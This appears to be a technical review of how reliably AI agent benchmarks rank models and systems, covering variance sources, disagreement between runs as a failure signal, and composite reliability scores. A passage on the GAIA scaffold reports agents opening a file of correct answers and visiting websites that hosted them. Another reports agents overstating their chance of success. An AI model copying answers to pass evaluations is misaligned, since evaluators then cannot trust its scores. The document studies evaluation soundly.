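The analyst first chooses what to measure, such as pupils, and which conditions the result should generalise over, such as topics and examiners. The analyst then divides the variance into main effects and interactions. An examiner who takes five marks off every essay has a main effect. An examiner who likes one pupil's style more than other examiners do creates an interaction between pupil and examiner.

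For agents, the two might look like this:

| Success rate | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 35% | 52.5% |
| Model B | 50% | 45% | 47.5% |
| Average | 60% | 40% | 50% |

The scaffold's main effect is the 20-point gap between the column averages. By itself, it would lower both models' scores equally and would not change their order. The interaction reverses the order, with A 20 points ahead in scaffold 1 and 10 points behind in scaffold 2.

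The theory sums up how far an evaluation can be trusted to rank things with a reliability coefficient between 0 and 1:

reliability = σ_o² / (σ_o² + σ_δ²).

The numerator, σ_o², is the variance between the things being ranked, after averaging over all the conditions of interest. The denominator adds σ_δ², the variance that could change their order. If the two score components are uncorrelated, the coefficient equals the squared correlation between the observed scores and the scores that unlimited testing would produce.

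Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, apply this to agents. To rank models (M) on one benchmark with n_t tasks (T) and n_s scaffolds (S), they use

reliability = σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MT/n_t + σ²_MS/n_s + σ²_rest/(n_t n_s)).

The first added term comes from models that do unusually well or badly on particular tasks, the second from models that suit particular scaffolds, and the last from all remaining variation. Adding tasks shrinks the first and last terms but not the second.

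Ranking complete systems, each a model in a specific scaffold, changes which variance counts as noise. A scaffold that suits a model is now part of what makes the system good, so it belongs in the numerator:

reliability = (σ²_M + σ²_S + σ²_MS) / (σ²_M + σ²_S + σ²_MS + (σ²_MT + σ²_ST + σ²_rest)/n_t).

Suppose σ²_S is 0.5, σ²_rest is 3.29 and the other variances are all 1. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the reliability is 0.96 for systems and 0.64 for models, so the same runs would rank systems well but models rather poorly.

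### Models and scaffolds on nine benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues estimated these variances from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public set of agent results run by researchers at Princeton. It has 29,923 runs with 54 models and 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks, which include web browsing, programming and airline customer service. (They count the same model at two reasoning-effort settings as two models.)

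The estimated reliability of complete systems ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 across the benchmarks, while that of the underlying models ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. A leaderboard of this kind can therefore be useful for choosing a system even if it is a poor guide to which model is better in general.

They also define inter-scaffold reliability, which measures how well two scaffolds agree on the ranking of the models. It was lowest on Online-Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites, at 0.151, but this estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. It was highest, at 0.852, on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers.

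Even with unlimited tasks of the same kind, model reliability would rise by at most 0.097 on any benchmark. On Online-Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks, it would go from 0.148 to 0.153. As the number of tasks, n_t, grows, reliability approaches σ²_M/(σ²_M + σ²_MS/n_s), and only increasing the number of scaffolds, n_s, can raise that limit.

Hardy and colleagues say these limits apply to the scaffold coverage in their data, which is two or three scaffolds per benchmark, but the numbers fit their formula better if the limits are for a single scaffold. With one scaffold, model reliability and inter-scaffold reliability are almost equal, and the reported values for Online-Mind2Web are 0.148 and 0.151. If the limits are for one scaffold, averaging over several would improve reliability more than the headline figures suggest. By the same formula, two scaffolds and unlimited tasks would give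 a reliability of about 0.27 on Online-Mind2Web, and reaching 0.75 would take about 17 scaffolds.

A scaffold can also change which tasks get solved without changing the overall score much. When Hardy and colleagues analyzed all nine benchmarks together, they found an 84% probability that more variance came from scaffolds suiting particular tasks than from models suiting particular tasks.

The main weakness in the evidence is that few models ran in more than one scaffold. On USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, there are 13 models and two scaffolds but only 14 combinations, so only one model ran in both. If its two scores differ, one scaffold may be better in general or may just suit that model. Estimates for such a benchmark depend heavily on the statistical model's assumptions. Most of the benchmarks also pair a general-purpose scaffold with one designed for the benchmark, and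 two general-purpose scaffolds might produce more similar scores.

Reliability also depends on which models are compared. It falls when the models are close in ability, since there is less variance to detect, and rises when a few very weak ones are added. Even if reliability is 0.99 for a whole list of systems, the top two may be in the wrong order. Hardy and colleagues found that for many neighbouring models in their combined ranking, the order was close to a coin toss. They also found that absolute scores were much less reliable than rankings.

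### Why single runs hide the noise

The term σ²_rest in these formulas combines run-to-run noise with the three-way interaction, which is a lasting tendency of one model in one scaffold to do unusually well or badly on one task. For example, a model that generally handles long web pages well might always fail on one website in one scaffold, because that scaffold cuts the page off just before the button the model needs.

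If this model fails on that website in its only run, we can't tell whether the failure was bad luck or would happen every time. Twenty more runs would show which, but the leaderboard data rarely include repeated runs of the same combination. Hardy and colleagues therefore combine both kinds of variation in one term in their main analysis.

They don't estimate the size of that term from the data either. Their statistical model treats a run as a success if a hidden quantity is above zero. This quantity is the sum of the effects of the task, model and scaffold, plus random noise from a logistic distribution with its variance fixed at π²/3, or about 3.29. This choice sets the scale for all the other variances.

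Combining noise and interaction in σ²_rest does little harm when ranking models, because the formula divides σ²_rest by the number of tasks and scaffolds. It matters more when deciding whether to repeat runs. Repeats will reduce σ²_rest if it is mostly noise, but they will add nothing if it is mostly interaction, because the agent will keep failing on the same website. High system reliability is also no evidence that a system behaves consistently. Its average over 300 tasks, and hence its rank, can be stable even if its result on any one task is unpredictable.

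### Attempts and scores

Wiedmann and colleagues did repeat their runs, testing 432 configurations of their agent five times each on four tasks. The agents had to find and operate specialist scientific models, for example to estimate from images how far away galaxies are. Their ICC is the share of variance between configurations rather than between tasks, and they estimated it with the correction for luck described above.

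These tasks have graded scores, so a few terrible runs can account for most of the variance. If nine runs score 0.8 and one scores −2, that one run accounts for 90% of the variance, because variance squares the distance from the mean. The average of a run that went completely wrong and nine careful ones is also a poor description of either kind.

Wiedmann and colleagues therefore first check whether each run is a genuine attempt, meaning that it beats a trivial answer by a set margin, and then measure how much the scores of the genuine attempts vary. Over the three tasks where the specialist model outperforms the agent's own model, differences between configurations explained 39.4% of the variance among all finished runs and 46.1% among genuine attempts. The remaining 54% of the variance among genuine attempts is the run-to-run noise reported in their abstract.

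The results for the individual tasks are less tidy:

| Task | Finished runs that were not genuine attempts | ICC, all finished runs | ICC, genuine attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy distances | 53.8% | 33.3% | 36.2% |
| Astronomy questions | 4.7% | 29.4% | 6.9% |
| DNA classification | 0.5% | 47.9% | 49.7% |
| RNA folding | 8.7% | 45.7% | 35.2% |

Leaving out the failed attempts lowered the ICC on two of the four tasks. Those failures must have been concentrated in certain configurations, so removing them also removed real differences between configurations. Wiedmann and colleagues warn that selecting runs by outcome can bias the estimate, so they report it both with and without the failed attempts.

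The split is most useful on the galaxy task. About 90% of finished runs failed to make a genuine attempt when the agent got no extra information. When it got a full recipe, every finished run made one, and the mean score matched the specialist model's own under all three time limits. A single variance figure would not have shown that the agents mostly failed because they didn't know how to use the specialist model, which is easier to fix than random variation.

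Runs that ran out of time got no score. They made up 19.3% of all runs and 38% of those on RNA folding. Neither ICC includes these runs, so both leave out the variation between finishing and not finishing.

### Scenarios, trials and judges

Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) also separate out the variation that comes from the grader. Their benchmark, *EVA-Bench*, tests agents that handle spoken customer service calls from a simulated caller in 213 scenarios. For four systems, they ran five trials of each scenario and had a language model judge each conversation three times. Differences between scores for the same conversation can only come from the judge, and any further variation between conversations in the same scenario comes from the trial.

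The table gives the range of each share over the four systems:

| Measure | Scenario | Trial | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion | 33–47% | 53–67% | Graded by a program |
| Faithfulness to policy and facts | 21–42% | 40–65% | 14–21% |
| Moving the conversation forward | 4–21% | 54–59% | 23–37% |
| Conciseness | 8–26% | 42–57% | 30–38% |

The trial was the largest source of variance in nearly every case. Bogavelli and colleagues conclude that the scores reflect the agents' behaviour rather than measurement noise. That conclusion is fair for task completion, but the judge accounted for over a third of the variance in some systems' conciseness scores.

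They also go too far in attributing the trial variance to the agents, because the simulated caller may word or pronounce a request differently each time. They check the caller automatically and had to regenerate 12% of the conversations, nearly always because the caller had strayed from its instructions. This check doesn't remove the ordinary variation between calls in which the caller follows its instructions. Separating the caller's variation from the agent's would require recorded or scripted callers.

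Because Bogavelli and colleagues ran every system on every scenario repeatedly, they could also measure how much a scenario's difficulty depends on the system, an interaction that single runs can't separate from noise. For task completion in the airline scenarios, 27% of the variance came from the scenario, 3% from the system, 12% from their interaction, and 58% from repetition. Across all their measures, the interaction accounted for 4% to 18% of the variance. "System" means the whole voice agent, so this interaction includes the effects of both model and scaffold. The figures suggest that much of the variance Hardy and colleagues had to leave in σ²_rest could be run-to-run noise, though voice agents may be noisier than the text-based agents on their leaderboard.

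### Dividing a fixed budget

For an agent's average score on tasks of a certain kind, Mustahsan and colleagues give the variance of an estimate from n tasks with r runs each:

variance = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nr).

With a fixed total of nr runs, the second term doesn't change, so the standard error is smallest when each run uses a different task. If σ_b² is five times σ_w², spreading 400 runs over 100 tasks instead of 10 cuts the standard error by 68%.

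This changes when the benchmark has no more tasks, or when the evaluator cares only about those tasks. Take the SWE-bench example, with within-task and between-task variances of about 0.113 each:

| Design | Standard error for tasks of this kind | Standard error for these tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tasks, 1 run each | 2.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 500 tasks, 10 runs each | 1.6 points | 0.5 points |
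| 5,000 tasks, 1 run each | 0.7 points | 0.5 points |

Running each task ten times is therefore a good way to find out whether an update improved the agent on this benchmark, but it adds much less to an evaluator's knowledge of how the agent performs on other software issues.

If the aim is to rank models regardless of scaffold, extra runs should usually go to more scaffolds. Dividing the noise part of σ²_rest by r as well adds repeats to the model formula. The next table uses the variances from the earlier imaginary example, with the 3.29 for σ²_rest assumed to be 1 of three-way interaction and 2.29 of noise. Each design uses 600 runs per model.

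| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per combination | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2 | 1 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 2 | 3 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 6 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 12 | 1 | 0.90 |

The table doesn't include the work of setting up a new scaffold, and near-copies of one scaffold wouldn't count as separate scaffolds. For someone who will only use one scaffold, differences between scaffolds don't matter, and adding tasks is again the better choice.

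If the ranking should hold across different kinds of work, it also helps to spread the tasks over several benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues project that, for the same number of tasks, model reliability would rise from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with nine. The leaderboard's full set of runs cost more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues estimate that running 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144, or 83% less, and give a reliability of about 0.71.

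As a check, they compared their adjusted ranking with four outside benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.79 for the adjusted ranking and 0.46 for a plain average of scores. Each comparison included only 6 to 20 models, and the improvement was not clearly different from zero on any of the four benchmarks.

Measuring consistency requires repeated runs. Pass^k, the within-task variance and the ICC all need at least two runs of the same task, however many tasks there are. Bogavelli and colleagues used five trials for their main results and three for tests with accents and background noise. They report that with three trials, the 95% range for a system's task completion was 3.4 points wide. This range is too narrow because they compared the average of three trials with the average of five that included those three, a method that would give a range of zero for all five trials. After correcting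 for the overlap, the range is about 5 points wide with three trials and 4 with five. Both are small compared with the gaps of 10 points or more between many of their systems.

Grading the same run again is cheaper than a new run, but it reduces only the variance that comes from the judge. For one system's conciseness score, differences between repeated conversations accounted for 42.5% of the variance and the judge for 37.5%. Judging each conversation three times would cut their combined contribution from 80% to 55% of the original variance. Running a second conversation and judging both once would cut it to 40%.

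All these choices depend on variances that evaluators rarely know in advance, so starting with a pilot makes sense. The pilot should run several models in at least two scaffolds each and repeat some randomly chosen combinations of task, model and scaffold. If the repeats mostly give the same result, evaluators can use the remaining runs for new tasks and scaffolds.

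## Does disagreement between runs predict failure?

Disagreement between runs could serve as a warning sign in real use, because detecting it doesn't require knowing the right answer. If a question has one right answer and ten runs give seven different answers, at least six of the seven are wrong. Different paths are weaker evidence of failure than different answers because two paths can both be good, but an agent that takes many paths has probably gone wrong on some of them.

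Agreement is harder to interpret, because an agent can make the same mistake every time. Suppose runs of a task succeed with probability p, all successful runs reach the same result, and two failed runs reach the same wrong result with probability c. A successful run then agrees with another run with probability p, and a failed run does so with probability (1−p)c. Agreement is a sign of success only if p is larger than (1−p)c, which simplifies to

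p > c/(1+c).

If wrong results match 10% of the time, agreement between runs makes a correct result more likely on any task with a success rate above 9%. If wrong results always match, this is true only when the success rate is above 50%.

### 8,000 runs on HotpotQA

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Aman Mehta tested an agent with tools to search for article titles, retrieve an article and submit an answer. Four models attempted the same 200 HotpotQA questions ten times each at a temperature of 0.7. A path is the sequence of actions in one run.

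| Model | Accuracy, at most two paths | Accuracy, four or more paths | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 0.62 |

The AUROCs measure how well the number of paths (for Gemini) or the entropy of the answers (for the other three models) predicts whether the most common answer is wrong. Mehta reports only the best measure for each model, apparently chosen using the same questions, so the AUROCs may be slightly too high.

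### Controlling for difficulty

Hard questions could cause both many paths and wrong answers. To check this, Mehta measured each question's difficulty by its average accuracy across all four models. This gave 132 easy questions (80% or higher), 32 medium ones and 36 hard ones (below 40%). The table shows each model's accuracy on its consistent questions (at most two paths) minus its accuracy on its inconsistent ones (four or more), in percentage points.

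| Questions | Gemini | Llama | GPT-5 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 45.3 | 17.6 | 32.8 | 26.1 |
| Easy | 16.5 | 11.2 | 6.8 | −0.5 |
| Medium | 34.3 | 6.7 | 15.0 | 6.4 |
| Hard | −4.2 | −5.6 | 8.9 | −5.8 |

The gaps are much smaller when questions are grouped by difficulty, and some groups contain fewer than ten questions. Mehta also calculated the partial correlation between the number of paths and accuracy, adjusting for difficulty. It was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for both GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude. The abstract's claim that the gap "survives controls for task difficulty" is well supported for Gemini, weakly supported for GPT-5 and Llama, and unsupported for Claude. Mehta suggests that Claude was consistent and right too often for the test to detect an association.

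The adjustment may also be too strong. Each model's own accuracy makes up a quarter of the difficulty measure, so adjusting for difficulty removes part of what the analysis is meant to explain. Measuring difficulty from the other three models' accuracy would avoid this.

How much the adjustment matters depends on how disagreement will be used. Someone choosing tasks to review can use disagreement even if it only indicates difficulty, because hard tasks are worth reviewing. A developer who hopes to make an agent more accurate by making it more consistent needs stronger evidence, ideally from an experiment that changes the agent's consistency.

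### Consistent errors

On the hard questions, models were consistent in 61 cases, and their most common answer was marked wrong in 52 of them. About 30% of those 52 were grading errors, such as rejecting "Pasek and Paul" because the reference answer was "Pasek & Paul". The rest were real mistakes that the agent kept repeating. With more lenient grading, consistent answers were more accurate for all four models, even on hard questions.

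The next table covers all 200 questions. Its last column shows the number of consistent errors divided by the number of questions on which the most common answer was wrong. Mehta gives this figure for Claude and Llama, and the same calculation gives the other two.

| Model | Consistent | Consistent and wrong | Share of errors that were consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.5% | 10.0% | 61% |
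| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 9.0% | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.0% | 9.0% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.5% | 5.5% | 25% |

The more consistent the model, the larger the share of its errors that occurred without disagreement between runs. Repeated mistakes also limit how much voting helps. Taking the most common of three answers raised accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed gave 87–88% accuracy for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, but left 38–46% of the questions unanswered. Gemini reached only 73%, about one percentage point above its normal accuracy.

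Coding agents can repeat mistakes even more often. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks. On 19 tasks, GPT-5 submitted a patch in all five runs, and every patch failed the tests. The same happened on 33 tasks for Llama 4 Maverick, 7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one task, the right fix was to remove an automatic conversion from the astronomy library Astropy. All five of Claude's runs kept the conversion and added a warning, and GPT-5 misread the task in the same way.

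Five failures don't prove that an agent always fails, since an agent with a 20% chance of success would fail five times in a row 33% of the time. Mehta also describes the wrong patches for a task as "nearly identical", but their average text overlap was only 0.18 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. They were much more alike than patches for different tasks, as expected, since attempts to fix the same bug usually edit the same code. Comparing the patches might therefore have revealed some disagreement that counting submissions did not.

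Step-by-step reasoning seems to make errors fewer but more repetitive. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without reasoning using the same parameters. On five sets of maths, science and general knowledge questions, reasoning raised the chance that two wrong answers coincide (c in the formula above) in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on MATH-500, c rose from 0.38 to 0.51, so the success rate above which agreement is a good sign rose from 28% to 34%. Reasoning also cut the number of questions that the model usually got wrong by a factor of 2.7 on average. These models used no tools, so the size of the effect could differ for agents.

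Agreement between runs can be almost useless for predicting whether an answer is correct on questions that a model often gets wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1 on GPQA-Diamond. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of the answers agreed. The shared answer was correct in 52% of those cases, compared with an overall accuracy of 48%. The data came from students in a graduate course who hadn't recorded the exact model version, but Ding found a similar pattern when repeating the test on 48 questions with a known version.

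Models also make consistent errors on tests where they score almost perfectly. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that the leading models tested on the US law school entrance exam gave few wrong answers and usually repeated them in all five samples.

### Longer tasks and harmless differences

Counting paths works less well when an agent has more actions to choose from. *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the path count with three newer models on ALFWorld, WebShop and AppWorld. The path count's average AUROC was 0.63, but on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, it was between 0.48 and 0.53, no better than guessing. Agents on AppWorld used around 200 different functions, and their runs averaged 16 to 28 steps. Almost every one of the ten runs probably took a different path, so the count would have been close to ten on both easy and hard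 tasks.

Ma and colleagues propose comparing actions only when runs have reached the same situation. If n_v runs reach situation v, then S_v is the share of pairs of those runs that take the same action there. The score for the task is

S = Σ_v n_v S_v / (total number of actions in all runs).

Situations that only one run reaches count as zero. In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to put a saltshaker on a cabinet. Five runs began by looking around, and the other five went straight to a countertop. Of the 45 possible pairs of runs, 20 agree on the first action, so S_v is 0.44. All ten runs succeeded despite this disagreement.

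The score had an average AUROC of 0.81, but some of its success may come from detecting long runs. Failed ALFWorld runs took two to three times as many steps as successful ones, and a long run has more chances to reach situations that no other run reaches, which lowers the score. Ma and colleagues didn't compare the score with a simple step count, which would have been a useful baseline because the step number predicted success well in Lin and colleagues' ALFWorld experiments.

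Some disagreement between runs was harmless in other experiments too. On HotpotQA, Llama took four or more different paths on 52% of the questions, but its most common answer was right on nearly three-quarters of them. In the coding experiment, Claude's patches for the same task varied more than any other model's, yet Claude solved the most tasks.

Yagubyan found that 90% of runs were correct when an agent used its tools in a similar order each time, compared with 61% when the order varied more. Variation in the arguments passed to the tools was not significantly related to success. However, his grading rules required certain tools. A run that skipped one failed automatically and also had a different tool sequence, so the grading itself creates part of the link between order and success.

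Comparing the results of runs as well as their steps, in line with the standard that Mandl and colleagues propose, helps to distinguish harmless disagreement from disagreement that may signal failure. If a booking task allows only one final database state and two runs end in different states, at least one has failed. This test doesn't work for open requests such as "help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", one of Yagubyan's tasks, because several results could be equally good.

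### Repeated runs, token probabilities and self-assessment

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, compared how well three kinds of signal predict whether a model's run at temperature 0 succeeds. They tested five models on 200 tasks from the function-calling benchmark BFCL-v4 and 278 from the retail, airline and telecom parts of τ²-bench. Each model attempted every task once at temperature 0 and three more times at 0.7.

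Token-probability scores used the probabilities of the tokens in the agent's actions. For self-assessment, the model read the record of its run and judged whether it had succeeded. Agreement scores measured how well the main run matched the other three, based on the types of action, the final message, or another language model's judgment of whether two runs had reached the same outcome.

| Signal | Mean AUROC | Extra cost per task |
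|---|---|---|
| Agreement on actions | 0.71 | Three runs |
| Self-assessment | 0.69 | One model call |
| Agreement on outcome, judged by a model | 0.69 | Three runs and three model calls |
| Token probabilities | 0.63 | None |
| Agreement on final message | 0.60 | Three runs and a small classifier |

These averages use the best version of each signal for each combination of model and dataset. This favours signals with more versions, and agreement on actions had four versions while self-assessment had two. The difference between 0.71 and 0.69 is therefore not evidence that repeated runs work better than asking the model. Token probabilities did poorly despite having the most versions. With Qwen3.5-9B on the telecom tasks, one token-probability score had an AUROC of 0.73 when averaged over all turns and 0.23 when taken from the first turn.

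On the airline tasks, the best measure of agreement between runs predicted failure better than the best self-assessment for all five models. With only 50 tasks, the difference was statistically clear for just one model, Qwen3.5-9B.

For GPT-4o mini on the telecom tasks, judged agreement had an AUROC of 0.34, so higher agreement was a sign of failure. Only 11% of the model's runs succeeded. By the formula above, agreement at that success rate predicts failure when two wrong results match more than about 12% of the time. Bouchard and Chauhan also attribute the result to the judge mostly comparing failures with other failures.

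Results differ on whether models' stated confidence predicts failure better than their behaviour across runs. On HotpotQA, stated confidence had AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.55, compared with 0.65 to 0.74 for behaviour across runs. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.77, clearly better than the path count. The tasks and the wording of the confidence questions both differed, so either could explain the different results.

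The studies also define failure differently. Ma and colleagues predict whether at least half of ten runs succeed. The MATU experiments apparently predict whether any of ten runs fails, with AUROCs from 0.55 to 0.75.

### Choosing which tasks to review

Suppose an agent has attempted 100 tasks. Repeated runs show that it is consistent on 60 of them, with a success rate of 85%, and inconsistent on the other 40, with a success rate of 55%. A person then reviews the inconsistent tasks and recognises every failure.

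| | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 60 consistent tasks, accepted | 51 | 9 |
| 40 inconsistent tasks, reviewed | 22 | 18 |

The review catches 18 of the 27 failures, but more than half of the reviewed tasks did not fail. As a predictor of failure, the split has an AUROC of 0.68, which is typical of the figures above.

Reviewing 40 tasks at random would catch about 11 failures, so choosing them by the signal catches 7 more for the same amount of work. But 15% of the accepted tasks are still wrong, which may be tolerable for suggesting film titles but would be far too high for cancelling airline tickets.

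Running the same agent more often is unlikely to reveal the nine missed failures if it makes the same mistake each time. A check that doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour, such as a software test or a rule that blocks changes to basic economy tickets, would be more likely to catch them. Running a different model may also help, because in the coding experiment 16 tasks produced repeated failures of this kind in only one of the four models, though 7 did so in at least three.

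### The cost of ten runs

Repeated runs are cheap for short questions. Three runs of a HotpotQA question cost $0.03 to $0.15, so ten would cost about $0.10 to $0.50. On SWE-bench Verified, a single run cost $0.62 with GPT-5 and $3.26 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

At GPT-5's price, nine extra runs of each of the 100 tasks would cost $558. A reviewer choosing tasks at random would have to check about 67 of them to find 18 failures. Using disagreement between runs to choose the tasks saves about 27 of those reviews, so the extra runs are worth their cost if a review costs more than about $21. At Claude's price, a review would have to cost more than $110. If three runs predicted failure as well as ten, these thresholds would fall to about $5 for GPT-5 and $24 for Claude.

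Stopping the repeated runs early would save money but lose most of the information about failure. On HotpotQA, agreement at the second step predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.60. Monitoring the first two steps, as Yagubyan advises, may therefore catch many differences between runs without identifying the ones that lead to failure.

Asking an agent to estimate its own chance of success takes less compute than repeating runs, but the estimates can be far too high. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) tested coding agents on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of software changes. After a run, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated its chance of success at 73% on average, but its true success rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77%, and its true rate was 22%. A rule that accepts any patch with at least 70% confidence would let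 many failures through. Reviewing the 40 tasks with the lowest confidence avoids that problem because it depends only on their ranking.

An agent's past work may provide a better signal without repeated runs. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) describes a method that estimates confidence in a single run by retrieving stored experience. Its AUROC was 0.78 to 0.85 on SWE-bench Verified and averaged 0.86 on AppWorld, where stated confidence scored 0.72. The estimates improved as the store grew, so a newly deployed agent would benefit less until it had built up its own record.

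## What do composite reliability scores measure?

Disagreement between runs is one sign that an agent may be unreliable. Before letting an agent deal with customers, a company would also want to know how well it handles faults and reworded requests, whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy, and how much damage its mistakes do. A composite reliability score combines such measures into one number or a short profile.

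A prominent example is the profile by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton, which has twelve measures in four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. An early preprint contained an error, so the figures and formulas below come from the final version, published at the ICML 2026 machine learning conference.

### From twelve measures to one score

| Dimension | Measure | What it describes | Weight in the overall score |
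|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail | 1/9 |
| | Action mix | Whether runs use the same types of action equally often | 1/18 |
| | Action order | Whether runs take actions in the same order | 1/18 |
| | Resources | Whether runs cost about the same | 1/9 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal | 1/9 |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats change, relative to normal | 1/9 |
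| | Prompt | Accuracy when the request is reworded, relative to normal | 1/9 |
| Predictability | Brier score | How close stated confidence is to the result | 1/3 |
| | Calibration | Agreement between confidence and success rate | None |
| | AUROC | Whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures | None |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of runs that break no rule | None |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are | None |

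As before, outcome consistency is the average of (2p−1)² over tasks, where p is a task's observed success rate. The two trajectory measures use action proportions and edit distance. Resource consistency is exp(−v), where v is the average coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of quantities such as cost, time and number of calls. If each quantity has a standard deviation equal to a quarter of its mean, the score is 0.78.

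Each robustness measure is the accuracy under altered conditions divided by the normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when users reword their requests has a prompt robustness of 0.9.

The Brier score is

1 − (1/n) Σ (c_i − y_i)²,

where c is the agent's confidence in run i and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A success stated with 90% confidence contributes 0.99, and a failure stated with 90% confidence contributes only 0.19. The score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell successes from failures, so it alone represents predictability in the overall score:

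overall reliability = (consistency + robustness + predictability)/3.

This gives the Brier score three times the weight of outcome consistency.

Safety has its own formula:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of violations.

The severity weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because averaging could hide rare disasters, and they recommend treating it as a hard constraint. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, broke a rule in 64% of its τ-bench runs, with an average severity of 0.7, so its safety score was 0.55. Its overall reliability score, which excludes safety, was 0.70.

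However, the safety score is itself an average, so an agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of its runs and otherwise breaks no rules scores 0.99.

### The error in the preprint

To score a task, the preprint divided the variance of the task's results by p(1−p), the variance that a success rate of p implies, and subtracted the ratio from 1. But it calculated the variance of the results with the usual correction for small samples, which multiplies it by K/(K−1) for K runs. With five runs, the ratio was therefore 1.25 for every task with mixed results, so the score was −0.25, which the software raised to 0.

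| Successes in five runs | 0 or 5 | 1 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrected version | 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

The preprint's measure was therefore only the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. Four readers noticed the mistake, according to the project's dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

The corrected measure still depends on the number of runs. If a task has a true success rate of 0.5, its score should be 0, but five runs never split exactly in half. The possible scores are 1, 0.36 and 0.04, with probabilities of 2/32, 10/32 and 20/32, and their average is 0.2. In general, if C is the score that the true success rates would give, the expected score from K runs is

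C + (1 − C)/K.

The Princeton researchers chose this because they wanted to describe the runs they observed, not estimate a wider population. But a company deciding whether to deploy an agent cares about future runs, and the score is too high for that purpose. The coding agent that Podivilov and colleagues ran five times on 32 test cases would score 0.59, while an estimate without this bias gives 0.49. Scores from different numbers of runs are also not comparable until the bias is removed by calculating (K × score − 1)/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs per test case.

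### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 165 validation tasks of GAIA and 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which earlier work had found errors such as wrong answer keys. They used a single scaffold for each benchmark, so the results describe the models in those scaffolds.

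Rabanser and colleagues planned to run every task five times. They set the temperature to 0 for models that allow it and kept the default settings for reasoning models. They attribute the remaining variation to sources other than sampling, such as rounding and server load. This explanation can't hold for reasoning models whose default settings include sampling. Comparing consistency between the two groups therefore mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the settings.

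For the robustness tests, GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. The researchers also injected tool faults and changed data formats, for instance from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". After each run, the agent saw the record of its work and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o judged rule violations and their severity.

The final version also repaired the GAIA scaffold. Agents had been able to open a file that contained the correct answers, and some had gone directly to websites that hosted them. An agent that copies the correct answers is both accurate and consistent, so such leaks can raise the reliability score too. A missing software import had also made agents fail every task with an Excel file, and outcome consistency would give those repeated failures a perfect score.

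The newest model on the dashboard is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026, and the developers say they had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8. Princeton University's *HAL*, the leaderboard that Hardy and colleagues analysed, has stopped adding new models while its developers work on measuring reliability.

### Small gains over 24 months

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. They found moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The dashboard has detailed τ-bench results for individual models, including Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku*, Princeton University's *GPT-5.2* and Princeton University's *GPT-5.5*:

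| τ-bench, 26 tasks | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Action mix | 0.760 | 0.857 | 0.883 |
| Action order | 0.613 | 0.754 | 0.815 |
| Brier score | 0.380 | 0.695 | 0.844 |
| Robustness | 0.979 | 0.922 | 0.973 |
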